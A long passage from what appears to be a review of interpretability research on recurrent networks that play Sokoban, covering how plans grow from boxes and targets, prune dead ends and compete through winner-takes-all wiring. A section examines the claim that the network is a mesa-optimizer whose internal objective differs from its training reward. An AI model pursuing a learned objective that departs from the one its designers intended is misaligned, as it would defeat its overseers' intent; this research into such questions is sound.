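The table also assumes that every operation extends the path, which requires channels for the same direction in successive layers. If only one layer had a box-right channel, the path could grow only when that layer processed its own output at the next tick, so it would gain one square per tick, or three per move. With box-right channels in all three layers, it can gain one square per layer, or nine per move. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason the network has so many channels for the same direction,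 along with keeping near and distant moves apart.

The channel list fits this explanation better for some directions than for others. Box-left and box-right channels appear in all three layers, but the second layer has no box-up channel and the third has no box-down channel. Some combined path channels could fill the gaps, since L1H8 responds to pushes up as well as down, and L2H18 to pushes down and left. Whether paths grow through those two channels is unknown.

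The measured growth is also well below the ceiling. On a 20×20 level, the activations spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. Taufeeque and colleagues present this as evidence of rapid growth, and it exceeds what a single layer could do in one move. But the network applies 36 successive convolutions in four moves, and the encoder may have supplied the first few squares. So either most operations strengthen squares already on the path, or something else limits the speed. The corridor arithmetic gives a lower bound on planning time.

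### Extension kernels in the weights

The strongest evidence that plans grow both forward and backward comes from averaging the kernels of the FAR.AI network. The maps in the path channels are shifted, so a kernel that extends a path correctly can look misplaced in the raw weights. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for these shifts, then averaged the kernels that connect box-movement channels for the same direction. One set of averages has its large weights on the side that extends a path forward, and the other has them on the side that extends it backward. The remaining weights are close to zero.

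They then repeated the analysis on the four networks trained from other random starts. A program had labelled the channels in these networks by checking whether each channel's activation predicted moves in one direction with an AUC above 0.95. The program makes a fair number of mistakes, since its choice of box and agent channels on the original network matched the manual labels with an F1 score of 73.7%. All four networks still had the same forward and backward pattern in their averaged kernels, so the extension kernels are unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks share an architecture and a game.

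Taufeeque and colleagues also show the individual kernels from box-down channels to box-down channels, which are much messier. They report that many have the expected pattern but most do not. The extension kernel therefore describes what a group of connections does on average, and a single connection picked at random would probably not resemble it.

How much this weakens the result depends on what the averaging leaves out. Within one gate, the contributions from different channels add up, so if several box-down channels carry similar values, their combined effect is close to what the average kernel predicts. But the gates multiply one another, and an average over kernels that feed different gates ignores this. If a pattern appears only in the average, individual connections may also serve other purposes.

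### Watching plans grow

Before anyone examined the weights, Bush and colleagues argued that plans in the Cambridge network grow in both directions. They drew an arrow wherever their 1×1 probe predicted a box push, and repeated this over the first few ticks or moves of a puzzle to show the plan forming. They present five examples of growth forward from a box, five of growth backward from a target, and five in which several pieces of a plan grow at once.

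In one forward example, arrows extend from the box at the bottom right until they connect with a route segment that has grown back from the target at the top right. In one backward example, a route extends between the first and fifth ticks from a target at the lower right to a nearby box. In one parallel example, two routes grow back from different targets during the second tick.

Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They designed all of these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they chose the examples to illustrate each pattern. The fifteen examples show that each kind of growth can happen, but not how often it happens on ordinary levels or whether most routes grow from the box, the target or both.

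The decoded pictures alone also cannot show whether a plan extends square by square or activation rises along the whole route at once, but faster near the target. An arrow appears only when the score for some direction overtakes the score for "never", so in both cases the arrows would appear one after another from the target backward. In three of the five forward examples and three of the five backward ones, there is only one picture per move, with nine convolutions between pictures. The kernels in the FAR.AI network make square-by-square extension more likely, but that is a different network.

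The examples of parallel planning need the least supporting evidence because parallel growth follows from the architecture. A convolution applies the same kernel to every square at once, so a network that can extend one path with a convolution will extend every active path in the same operation. This may also explain why the Cambridge network can form plans on boards with five or six boxes after training only on boards with four, since the extra boxes and targets just give paths more places to start.

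In another test, the Cambridge network formed routes connecting boxes to targets even on boards with no agent, where nothing can move. This fits an account in which box routes start from boxes and targets and the agent's walk is added separately. In some of these levels, the network formed a plan but lost it many moves later, which Bush and colleagues could not explain.

Two further experiments on the Cambridge network quantified this growth. The first held the agent still for five moves at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and measured how well the probes' predictions at each tick matched what the agent later did. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, so the plans improve gradually and are not complete at the first tick. The score does not measure whether the plans grow forward or backward.

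The second experiment used levels with a corridor of 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares, with 80 levels for each length. Their layout resembles that of the Cutoff levels, where the obvious push of the near box blocks the way to another box and target at the far end, so the network has to take the far end into account before it moves. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, it needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra moves respectively, or one more for every four additional squares of corridor.

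That regular increase is good evidence that information about the far end travels along the corridor at a limited speed, about four squares per move, which is again below the ceiling of nine. The increase doesn't show which direction a path grows, because a path growing from the agent into the corridor would also take longer in a longer corridor. Bush and colleagues rely on five more decoded examples for the direction, all with the longest corridor. In these, the agent's planned walk extends backward from the box at the far end, and once it reaches the entrance, the planned first push changes to one that moves the near box out of the way.

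### Larger boards and stronger weights

If extension kernels build the plans, making them stronger should let plans reach further. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on boards much larger than the 10×10 training boards.

The network's recurrent layers work on boards of any size, but its final stage accepts only a 10×10 board, so the researchers replaced that stage with a linear probe from their 2024 work. The probe has 135 parameters and predicts the next move from the last layer's hidden state with 77.9% accuracy. In the 2024 work, they had found that the network could solve some levels two to three times the area of its training boards but could also fail on simple levels.

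The network solves one such level, a zig-zag of alleys, at sizes up to 15×15 but fails on every larger board. It solves another, which requires it to backtrack from a wrong route, at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On that 40×40 board, the activation of the box-movement channels faded as the path grew, and the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the kernels became only as strong as the small training boards required.

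They then multiplied the kernels that read the layer below, and those that read the layer's own previous output, by 1.2 in every layer. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. It still failed on much larger levels, because the activation again faded before the path was complete. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 backtracking level got stuck in a loop. The network could no longer abandon the wrong route, and activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and apparently at random.

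Simple arithmetic accounts for all three outcomes if each square passes a fixed share of its activation to the next. This example uses an invented share of 0.8.

| Weights multiplied by | Share passed on | Left after 15 squares | Left after 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 5.5 | 93 |

If the share is below 1, every path eventually fades, and the scaling only delays this. If the share is above 1, activation grows with distance, though squashing functions cap it in the real network. Every path that has started would then tend to stay near the maximum, and negative signals from a dead end would have difficulty erasing a wrong one.

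The experiment supports the claim that the strength of the recurrent signal limits the length of a plan. It is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels in particular, because it scaled every recurrent connection, including those of channels that hold no path. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, and so did scaling all the network's weights. Scaling the path channels alone may upset the balance between plan growth and the signals that stop it, some of which come from channels that mark targets and other fixed features. Unlabelled channels may also help extend plans in ways that nobody has described.

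### How far the comparison with bidirectional search goes

In bidirectional search, a standard method in computer science, a program searches forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two searches reach the same position. Bush and colleagues wrote in their paper that the network's method strongly resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search. In the summary in their conference slides, they wrote more cautiously of "similarities to bidirectional search". The FAR.AI group uses the term for its own network without that qualification.

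The evidence that paths start at both boxes and targets, and that the kernels extend them in both directions, comes from the FAR.AI network's weights. Both findings hold for that network on any board, because the weights are the same for every input. The averaged extension kernels also appear in four other networks. The evidence that the paths from a box and a target meet to form one route in a given puzzle comes from selected pictures. Nearly all of these are from the Cambridge network, whose kernels were not part of the weight analysis. The FAR.AI group adds one picture, from the level with two equally good routes.

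Planning from both ends also saves the network much less computation than it saves a textbook bidirectional search. If each position allows three moves and the solution is six moves long, a forward search may have to examine $3^6 = 729$ positions at the last level, while two searches of depth three examine $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ at theirs. This saving grows exponentially with the length of the solution. In the network, a convolution updates every square whether or not a path has reached it, so growing plans from both ends can at most halve the number of operations.

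A search program stores whole board positions, so when its two searches meet, it has a valid solution. The network instead stores a direction on each square and plans for each box separately. When two pieces of path meet, they form a connected route for one box, but another box may still block that route, or the agent may be unable to reach the side it must push from. The network has to detect such problems after it has formed the route.

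Bush and colleagues attribute growth from both ends to Sokoban itself, which has obvious places to plan forward from (boxes) and backward from (targets). Their slides report signs of forward-only planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game, so the architecture alone does not seem to produce backward growth.

In the FAR.AI network, paths tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels described so far would lengthen a path equally whether or not it led towards a box or target, and the encoder reaches only four squares. Some other signal must carry the target's location across the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues have not identified it.

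## How the network stops, prunes and chooses between plans

The extension kernels lengthen any active path by a square, whatever lies ahead of it. On their own, they would extend planned pushes through walls and past targets, and two competing routes for the same box would both stay in the plan. Other weights in the FAR.AI network stop growth at walls and targets, erase paths that have reached a dead end, and select one direction where routes compete.

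### Stopping at walls and targets

In the corridor from the last section, the box is on square 1 and the target is on square 8, so the finished plan has a right push off each square from 1 to 7. The forward kernel would add a push off square 8, which would move the box off its target. The backward kernel would add a push off square 0, where there is no box.

Taufeeque and colleagues found this overspill in the network, along with the signals that cancel it. They calculated how much the settled path in one box-right channel, L0H17, contributes through the extension kernels to the $o$ gate of another, L1H13, in the next layer. This contribution extends past both ends of the path. On the same squares, the encoder and the first layer's target channels make negative contributions that counteract it. In general, stopping signals come either from the encoder, which reads the picture directly, or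 from hidden channels that mark fixed features such as targets. The agent-movement channels have separate stopping signals, which end a planned walk at the agent and at the boxes.

The encoder receives a new picture at every move, so the stopping points move with the box. After a push, the path can't grow back over the squares the box has left.

A stopping signal can do more than bring an activation down to zero. The cell state's old memory matters little in this network, so Taufeeque and colleagues approximate the hidden state as

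$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that stands in for that memory. Wherever the tanh term is positive, $h$ has the same sign as $o$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extension kernels add 0.5 to the $o$ gate on a wall square and the stopping signal adds −1.2. The total is −0.7, which tanh turns into −0.60, so the hidden state on the wall square becomes negative. A sigmoid gate would have given 0.33, and the wall square would have kept a weak trace of the plan. (Some channels mark planned moves with negative numbers, and there the signs are reversed. In what follows, "negative" means the opposite of the value that marks a plan.)

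### Pruning

The extension kernels multiply whatever value they read, so they pass negative values along a path just as they pass positive ones. The network uses this to erase paths that lead nowhere.

The kernels that erase a path run in the opposite direction to the kernels that built it. A path that grows forward from a box hits a wall at its last push, so the backward kernel carries the negative value from the end of the path towards its start. A path that grows backward from a target hits a wall at its earliest push, so the forward kernel carries the negative value towards the target.

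The stripped-down formula for a box-right channel shows this in numbers. With invented weights, it becomes

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = 0.4\,r(x) + 0.3\,r(x-1) + 0.3\,r(x+1)$$

The target is again on square 8. A path has grown back from it to square 5, and square 4 is a wall. The stopping signal holds the wall square at −2, and the encoder holds square 7, next to the target, at 1.

| Operations | Square 4 (wall) | Square 5 | Square 6 | Square 7 |
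|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.26 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| settled | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The forward term, $0.3\,r(x-1)$, spreads the wall's negative value to square 5. Without this term, the negative value would stay on square 4. The values end up changing linearly between the wall and the target, so the wall erases the part of the path nearer to it and leaves the part beside the target. A stronger wall signal would erase more of the path.

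The real network has squashing functions, gates and several layers, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe it similarly, treating a path's strength as an equilibrium between signals that travel along it in both directions. In the published paper's abstract, they make the limited claim that the negative values prune the last few steps of a path, which lets another plan emerge, and they call this "a form of backtracking".

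*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a similar but simpler mechanism. The network starts from the dead ends of a maze and marks them negative. It marks a junction negative if all the incoming branches are negative, and positive if any of them is positive. This always works in a maze without loops. Sokoban boards have open floor and many loops, so a wall doesn't mean the whole path behind it is useless, and it makes sense to erase only part of the path.

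### A path that runs into a wall

The most detailed evidence for pruning comes from the 20×20 backtracking level described in the last section. Taufeeque and colleagues follow the path that grows backward from its target through three squares, D1, D2 and D3.

At D1, the path can continue up or turn left. Because it grows backward, going up means planning downward pushes, and turning left means planning pushes to the right. The linear kernels are much stronger than the turn kernels, so the box-down activation at D1 is far higher than the box-right activation and suppresses it, and the path continues up. At D2 it hits a wall and turns left, continuing in L2H9, a long-term box-right channel, until it hits another wall at D3.

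There the $o$ gate of L2H9 becomes strongly negative, and the negative value spreads from D3 back towards D2 through the channel's forward kernels. The signal then has to pass round the corner at D2 into the box-down channels, which the turn kernels could do, and it eventually weakens the box-down activation at D1. The box-right activation at D1 can then rise, and the path grows along the other branch until it meets the path coming from the box. The correct route is complete about four moves after D3 becomes clearly negative.

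To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations on the wall squares near D3 positive by replacing them with their absolute values. The network no longer abandoned the branch, and its plan ran through the wall. This shows that the negative values keep the path out of the wall. The edit is a less clean test of whether they erase the branch, because it both removed the negative values and added positive ones, which amounts to adding planned pushes on the wall squares. Setting the values to zero would have separated the two effects.

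In a broader test, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded ordinary play on 512 levels and collected the moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative in the same channel. When they forced the neighbour to be positive, the planned square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels.

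The gap fits what each kind of channel does. Long-term channels hold moves that are still far off, so a sudden drop is likely due to a dead end further along the path. Short-term activations also fall when a rival direction suppresses them or when the agent completes the move, and making a neighbouring square positive wouldn't prevent either. A negative neighbour in short-term channels is therefore often a coincidence. The test covers only moments that already looked like pruning, so it doesn't show how often the network needs pruning to solve a level.

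### Choosing between open routes

Pruning removes paths that fail. When a box has two routes that both work, the network chooses between them with *winner-takes-all* wiring, which forms early in training. On each square, the short-term channels for each direction reinforce themselves and suppress the channels for other directions. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels between these channels, the weights from a direction to itself were positive and the weights between directions were negative. Together with the sigmoid in the $j$ gate, these weights approximate picking the largest value.

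A model with two channels shows why one direction has to win. Let $d$ be the box-down activation on a square and $r$ the box-right activation, with self-weight $s$ and suppression $k$:

$$d_{\text{new}} = s\,d - k\,r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = s\,r - k\,d$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$(d+r)_{\text{new}} = (s-k)(d+r), \qquad (d-r)_{\text{new}} = (s+k)(d-r)$$

The difference between the two grows relative to their sum at every operation, so a small lead becomes decisive. With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.3$, starting values of 0.52 and 0.48 become about 0.16 and −0.04 after six operations, which eliminates the route to the right. Both values shrink because this model receives no input, whereas in the network the encoder and the extension kernels keep adding activation. With $k = 0$, the values stay at 0.52 and 0.48 and both routes remain.

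Taufeeque and colleagues ran much the same comparison on the real network, using the level from the last section with two equally good routes. On the box's square, the down and right channels start with similar activations, though the down channel's is slightly higher. Over the next two moves, the down channel suppresses the right channel, which leaves a plan to go down first. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In their conference talk, they describe the edited network as unable to select a plan.

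An exact tie would never resolve in the two-channel model if both directions had the same self-weight. In the trained network, down has a larger self-weight than right, which breaks the tie. Neither route is better in this level, and the network goes down first because of this difference in weights.

The kernels that copy a box's route into the agent-movement channels also help the network choose between plans. One has weights of the opposite sign in its lower corners, which favours a single path when several run side by side.

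The evidence from other training runs is good, but slightly weaker than the evidence for the extension kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues write that most of their networks show the pattern, and that the weights between directions are negative in some cases and only weaker than the self-weights in others. Where they are only weaker, the strongest direction would pull ahead but could not directly switch the others off.

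Earlier experiments suggest that the network can still revise its choice of plan. In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used their probes to push the network towards one of two equally good routes, and it kept to that route. When they pushed it towards a worse route and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better plan and followed it.

### What the activations are worth

A standard planning program uses a *value function* to score positions or plans, then picks the plan with the best score. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path in the path channels plays this role. Targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the extension kernels spread both along the path. The network then chooses the direction with the strongest activation.

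If so, the values don't fully reflect the training reward. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a case where the network moves a box along a 13-square path even though a 7-square path is available. The longer path incurs at least 0.6 more in step penalties, so a value that followed the training reward would be higher for the shorter one. The network takes whichever path connects to the target first.

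Shorter paths usually connect first. By the corridor arithmetic, two ends growing towards each other need three operations to connect a straight path of 7 squares and six for one of 13. A longer path can connect first only if it has a head start or something delays the shorter one. The network's preference for short routes is therefore a by-product of how fast its kernels extend paths, and the activations do not encode length.

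These activations are separate from the network's value output, which has to reflect the step penalty to be accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this value by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would give a rough measure of the moves remaining. They report no test of this explanation.

### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs and match each to something in the network. The table compares them with the components of A*.

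| Component | In A* | In the FAR.AI network |
|---|---|---|
| States | complete board positions | a direction on each square, with each box planned separately |
| Transition model | the rules of the game | extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Heuristic: what to explore next | distance so far plus an estimate of the rest | strong linear kernels, weaker turn kernels, and channels that add to or subtract from a path |
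| Value: what to choose | length of the finished path | strength of activation, settled by winner-takes-all wiring |

The match is closest for the transition model, although the published abstract calls the kernels only part of one. It is loosest for the heuristic. A* uses its heuristic to choose which position to examine next and leaves the others for later. The network extends every active path at once, so its counterpart to a heuristic changes how strongly each path grows but does not reduce computation.

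Whether all this counts as search depends on the definition, and the strongest published case against calling it search comes from the same research group. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They tried to train a probe to read out the value of a plan and failed. The benefit of extra steps before the first move did not correlate with the number of positions that A* expanded on the same level. They saw the network revise plans, but found no sign that it held several at once.

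The 2025 analysis answers some of this. It shows two complete routes for one box side by side in the path channels, and a mechanism that keeps one and suppresses the other. The group's informal notes on individual channels are consistent with this. For example, they describe L1H25 as marking all possible paths to targets, and suggest that it is probably searching in the first few steps. If value is spread along a path as activation, a probe for one number per plan could easily miss it, which would make the failed value probe less of a problem.

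The network's activations separate a path that reaches a target from one that hits a wall, which is a crude evaluation, but the 2025 analysis does not show the network comparing predicted outcomes. When two paths both reach a target, the choice between them depends on which connected first and on small differences in the weights. The group's talk gives a looser definition, an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The FAR.AI network meets that definition only if "best" can mean "first to connect".

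When Taufeeque and colleagues announced their 2024 work on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised a different objection, asking whether the network might use extra steps before its first move to extract more elaborate features, as a deeper network without recurrence would, rather than to plan or search. No one in the thread replied directly.

Later findings weaken the contrast between planning and deeper feature extraction. Each extra tick applies three more convolutions, so a network that plans with its kernels is also a deeper feature extractor. According to the 2024 paper, a ResNet, which has no recurrence, also represents a plan that drives its moves. The case for planning depends on what the extra convolutions do. In this network, they lengthen paths, carry negative values back from walls and suppress rival directions. The box probe also shows the plan becoming longer and more accurate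 during extra steps. However, success on medium levels rises by 4.7 percentage points with six extra steps and then falls slightly beyond 16, whereas a search program would not normally do worse with more time.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

The dispute matters because of the AI safety concept of a *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, used this term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer, meaning it pursues an objective by searching internally through possible options. Training selects such a system for the rewards it earns, so its internal objective could differ from the one its designers intended. Researchers had discussed this risk for years with few concrete examples to study.

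Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer. Their 2024 announcement called it one on the basis of its behaviour. In 2025 they wrote that their work settles whether such systems exist, citing the planning process and the value carried by the path channels. They also identified a mismatch with the training objective, which they regard as benign: the reward penalizes every step, but the path channels do not account for path length.

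The group has since become more cautious in describing the network's parts than in describing the network as a whole. The published abstract uses the phrase "planning-like algorithm" and does not use the word "search". The talk describes "sort of a value function" but still concludes that the network is a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, so any doubt about whether the network searches also applies to the claim that it is a mesa-optimizer.

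Another commenter on the LessWrong post accepted that the network seems to plan, but doubted that it would behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that consistently picks the outcome it values most. The 13-square path supports this doubt, because a system that maximized anything like the training reward would have taken the shorter route.

The maze network can connect any two points in a maze, and its write-up accepts that this makes it "technically a learned optimizer". But it can pursue so few goals that the write-up considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban planner is much more complex, but its range of goals is also narrow. Its encoder starts paths at red squares, so moving a target changes the plan, but nothing in the known wiring would let it plan for anything except bringing boxes to targets. "Learned optimizer" is a defensible label for a system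 that selects among routes to a fixed kind of goal, but it is little evidence about whether the network has goals in the broader sense that worries safety researchers.

### Behaviour that the account does not explain

Winner-takes-all wiring may partly explain why a tiny change to the board, even to the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan that is no better. The wiring amplifies small leads, so even a faint signal can decide between two nearly tied routes. This doesn't explain which channels supply the faint signals or why those signals depend on the features they do.

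The known mechanisms do not determine when the agent switches between boxes, because each acts on a path for one box or on a single square. Probes from 2024 predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 score of 74.2%, and which target it would fill next with 54.3%. But editing the network along these probes changed its behaviour as intended only 5.5% and 4.6% of the time on average, respectively, so the probes had probably picked up a consequence of the decision rather than its cause.

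The pull of nearby boxes and targets on a growing path remains unexplained, as does the role of some unlabelled channels. The activations of these channels sometimes matter, and the network appears to use them more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics, after their suspected purpose.

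## When readable plans appear in training

Researchers found the path channels, the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all wiring in fully trained networks. To find out when a network begins to represent a plan, Bush and colleagues probed checkpoints of the Cambridge network from early in its training.

### Fifty checkpoints

They saved a checkpoint every 1 million steps for the first 50 million steps, the first fifth of the run. The FAR.AI network's winner-takes-all wiring appears between 10 and 19 million steps, which is within this window, although step counts in the two networks don't correspond exactly.

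At each checkpoint, the network played 1,000 levels from the unfiltered training set and 500 from the validation set. Bush and colleagues then trained new 1×1 probes for both concepts on the cell state of each layer. They needed new probes because the labels change with the network's play, and an old probe could fail if training had moved the plan to different channels.

The probes for the finished network had three times as many training episodes as the checkpoint probes, but this probably matters little. The finished network makes about 35 moves per level, so even a checkpoint that played equally short games would supply about 35,000 positions. Each position has 64 squares, and a probe has only 160 parameters.

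### Early scores

Both concepts become readable early in training. At 50 million steps, the scores are still somewhat below the finished network's 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes, depending on the layer. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network keeps improving its plans slightly for the rest of training. They plot a curve for each concept in each layer, but they do not specify in their discussion how many steps "early" means or name a concept or layer that came first.

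The raw scores would be a poor guide to which plan forms first anyway. Suppose, with an invented starting score and timing, that the box score in layer 2 and the agent score in layer 1 both start at 0.25 and rise in a straight line to their final values, 0.93 and 0.80, over 10 million steps. The two plans develop over exactly the same period, yet the box score passes 0.7 after 6.6 million steps and the agent score after 8.2 million. It would be fairer to compare when each curve has covered, say, half the distance to its own final value. Even then, checkpoints 1 million steps apart could not separate two events closer together than that.

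### What else moves the score

A rising probe score can mean that the network's plan is getting better, but other changes can raise or lower it too.

A checkpoint might score well above zero before it has learned to plan, because the probe can use information unrelated to planning. On the finished network's games, a 3×3 probe of the raw board scores about 0.5 for both concepts. The cell state on one square depends on squares well beyond a 3×3 patch, even in a network with random weights, because convolutions mix information across squares. Bush and colleagues describe no raw-board probes for the checkpoints, so it isn't known when the curves first rise above what the board alone would give. That baseline would also change between checkpoints, since an agent with simple habits is easy to predict from the board.

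Failed levels affect the score as well. An episode ends when the network solves the level or when it reaches a limit of between 115 and 120 steps, so a failed level contributes far more positions than a solved one. The finished network's average of 35 moves per level, with 2.7% of levels failed, implies about 33 moves for a solved level. If solved levels took 33 moves at every checkpoint, failed levels would supply these shares of the data:

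| Levels failed | Positions that come from failed levels |
|---|---|
| 2.7% | 9% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 78% |

Many of these positions come after the network has made the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the FAR.AI network then walks in cycles until time runs out. If the Cambridge network does something similar, it has few pushes left to plan in those positions, and the agent's path has no destination. A checkpoint could form good plans on the levels it solves and still get a low score because of positions from the levels it fails.

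A probe's F1 score also falls when pushes are rarer, even if the probe reads the plan equally well. In the finished network's data, a raw-board probe that answers "never" almost everywhere is right about 93% of the time on box pushes, so roughly 7% of squares have a push still to come, or under 2% for each direction. If a given push occurs on 1.7% of squares, a probe that finds 90% of them and wrongly marks 0.2% of the other squares has an F1 score of 0.89 for that class. If the push occurs on only 0.5% of squares, the same probe's score falls to 0.78, because false alarms make up a larger share of the squares it marks.

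Failed levels and rare pushes would make the early scores too low, so plans may have formed sooner than the curves suggest, but simple habits would make the scores too high. The evidence is stronger for the later part of the window, where scores are only somewhat below 0.80 to 0.93 and still much higher than the raw-board scores. The curves therefore show that the Cambridge network had readable plans well before the end of the first fifth of its training, but they don't reliably show when the first one appeared.

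### When plans start to improve with extra ticks

A readable plan might be only a fixed response to the board image. To test whether the plan improved with extra computation, Bush and colleagues repeated their waiting experiment (five forced waiting moves, or 15 ticks) at every checkpoint, using that checkpoint's probes. They then subtracted the macro F1 at the first tick from the macro F1 at the fifteenth.

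This difference also becomes positive early in training for both concepts. A large difference means that a checkpoint's plans move closer, over the extra ticks, to what the agent later does. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* explains that this matters because extra ticks would not necessarily make the plan more accurate if the network only remembered sequences of moves that had worked before, whereas a plan under construction should improve.

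Comparing the first tick with the fifteenth has two weaknesses. The probes were trained on activations after the third tick of a move, which matches the fifteenth tick but not the first. In the FAR.AI network, at least one channel has a different role at the first tick than at the third. If the same happens in the Cambridge network, a probe would read the first tick badly even if the plan were already there. The Cambridge network also starts each level with no stored plan, and a signal needs time to pass through the layers. Comparing the third tick with the fifteenth would remove the mismatch and most of this initial delay.

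The score also measures agreement with the network's own later moves, which need not be good moves. If a checkpoint's state drifted during the five waiting moves and its behaviour then followed the final state, its plan at tick 15 would match its behaviour better than its plan at tick 1, even if the earlier plan was just as good. Bush and colleagues therefore also needed to measure whether the extra time helps the network solve levels.

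### The link with extra thinking time

Each checkpoint played 1,000 medium levels, with and without five forced waiting moves at the start. Across checkpoints, the number of extra levels solved with waiting correlates strongly with the probe score, for both concepts and in all three layers. The checkpoints whose plans improve most over the 15 ticks also tend to gain the most levels.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network reliably starts to benefit from extra time only once its plans are sufficiently well formed. One would expect this if the plans are responsible for the benefit, because a network must be able to represent a plan before extra ticks can improve it.

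The correlation alone doesn't show that the plans cause the benefit, because all the checkpoints come from one training run and almost everything about a network improves during training. The number of extra levels solved would probably also correlate with the accuracy of the value output, or with the solve rate on easy levels. A third factor could be improving both the plans and the number of extra levels solved. The best evidence that the plans matter is still the experiment in which Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route by editing them, but they report it only for finished networks. Repeating the edits at each checkpoint would show when the plan starts to control the moves, which could be later than when a probe can first read it.

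Their appendix describes the extra levels as those that a checkpoint fails by default but solves after waiting. If they did not subtract the levels that it solves by default but fails after waiting, the count could be positive even if waiting did not improve the solve rate. For example, if waiting changed the outcome on 60 levels at random, with 30 gained and 30 lost, the count would be 30 extra levels, or 3%.

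Testing on medium levels may also make extra ticks seem to start helping later in training than they do. A weak checkpoint may fail nearly all of these levels with or without extra ticks, though the ticks might still help on easier levels. The gap between when plans become readable and when extra time becomes useful could then come from the difficulty of the test rather than from a separate stage of learning.

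Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of waiting in the FAR.AI network as its solve rate with eight waiting steps minus its solve rate with none, so levels that it solved only without waiting reduce the measured benefit. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of that run. The ability to use extra time therefore develops early in both networks, despite their different rewards and inputs. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) reported in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* that the benefit slowly fades later in training on easier levels but not on hard ones.

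### The same score from different planners

The probe curves cannot show whether the network learned to build plans forward, backward or in both directions at once. Each score combines every square on the board after the last tick of a move, so it depends on the finished plan and not on how the network built it.

Three hypothetical checkpoints could reach the same macro F1 in different ways. The first has encoder kernels that mark the squares near each box and target, but no working extension kernels. On an 8×8 board, these marks would cover many routes from end to end. The second extends paths backward from the targets but not forward. The third has learned that a box in a certain arrangement of walls usually goes a certain way, and it recalls that pattern without extending any paths.

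The gain over 15 ticks is some evidence against single-pass recall of a pattern, since a checkpoint that works that way should not improve after the first few ticks. But the gain is an average over all squares, so it cannot distinguish paths that grow from the box from paths that grow from the target.

A more detailed version of the same measurement could separate them. For each checkpoint, researchers could take the squares on a route that the agent later follows and record each square's distance from the box and from the target, and the tick at which it becomes readable. If the network only extends paths forward, squares near the box would become readable first and squares near the target last, apart from those that the encoder marks directly. If it extends paths in both directions, the middle of the route would become readable last. Long routes would be the most informative because the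 encoder cannot fill them in by itself. Bush and colleagues do not report such a breakdown, and their pictures of plans that grow from boxes and from targets all come from the finished network.

### Other networks

Bush and colleagues also looked for plans in four other networks, but only at the end of each network's training. The results can show that plans had formed by then, but not when they formed.

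Two of these are DRCs of a different shape, each trained for 100 million steps. One has a single layer that runs nine times per move, and the other has nine layers that run once. Both contain readable plans, which become more accurate when the agent waits. The nine-layer network solves 94.2% of unseen unfiltered levels, and five waiting moves let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels.

The single-layer network complicates the link between having plans and benefiting from extra time. Probes decode plans far better from its activations than from the raw board, its plans improve with time, and editing them changes its route. Yet five waiting moves, which give it 45 extra ticks, help it solve only 0.8% more medium levels. It solves 84.9% of unfiltered levels, so the medium levels may be too hard for it, as they may be for the early checkpoints of the Cambridge network.

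The other two networks trained for 250 million steps. One is a 24-block ResNet that plays Sokoban. Probes for its box pushes improve up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that it works out the box routes before the agent's path. That is the order within a single move, and the agent's plans could still have become readable first during training. The other network is the DRC that plays Mini PacMan. Probes found little sign of the Sokoban agent concept in it, and worked better with a version of the concept that looked only 16 steps ahead.

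## When the wiring that chooses between plans appears

Probe scores show when a classifier can read a plan from a network's activations. For one part of the FAR.AI network's planner, the weights also show when it formed. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the winner-takes-all wiring, through which planned directions compete for a square, from the start of training. They found that its weights had the right signs before 1% of training was complete but reached full strength only later.

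### The measure and the phases

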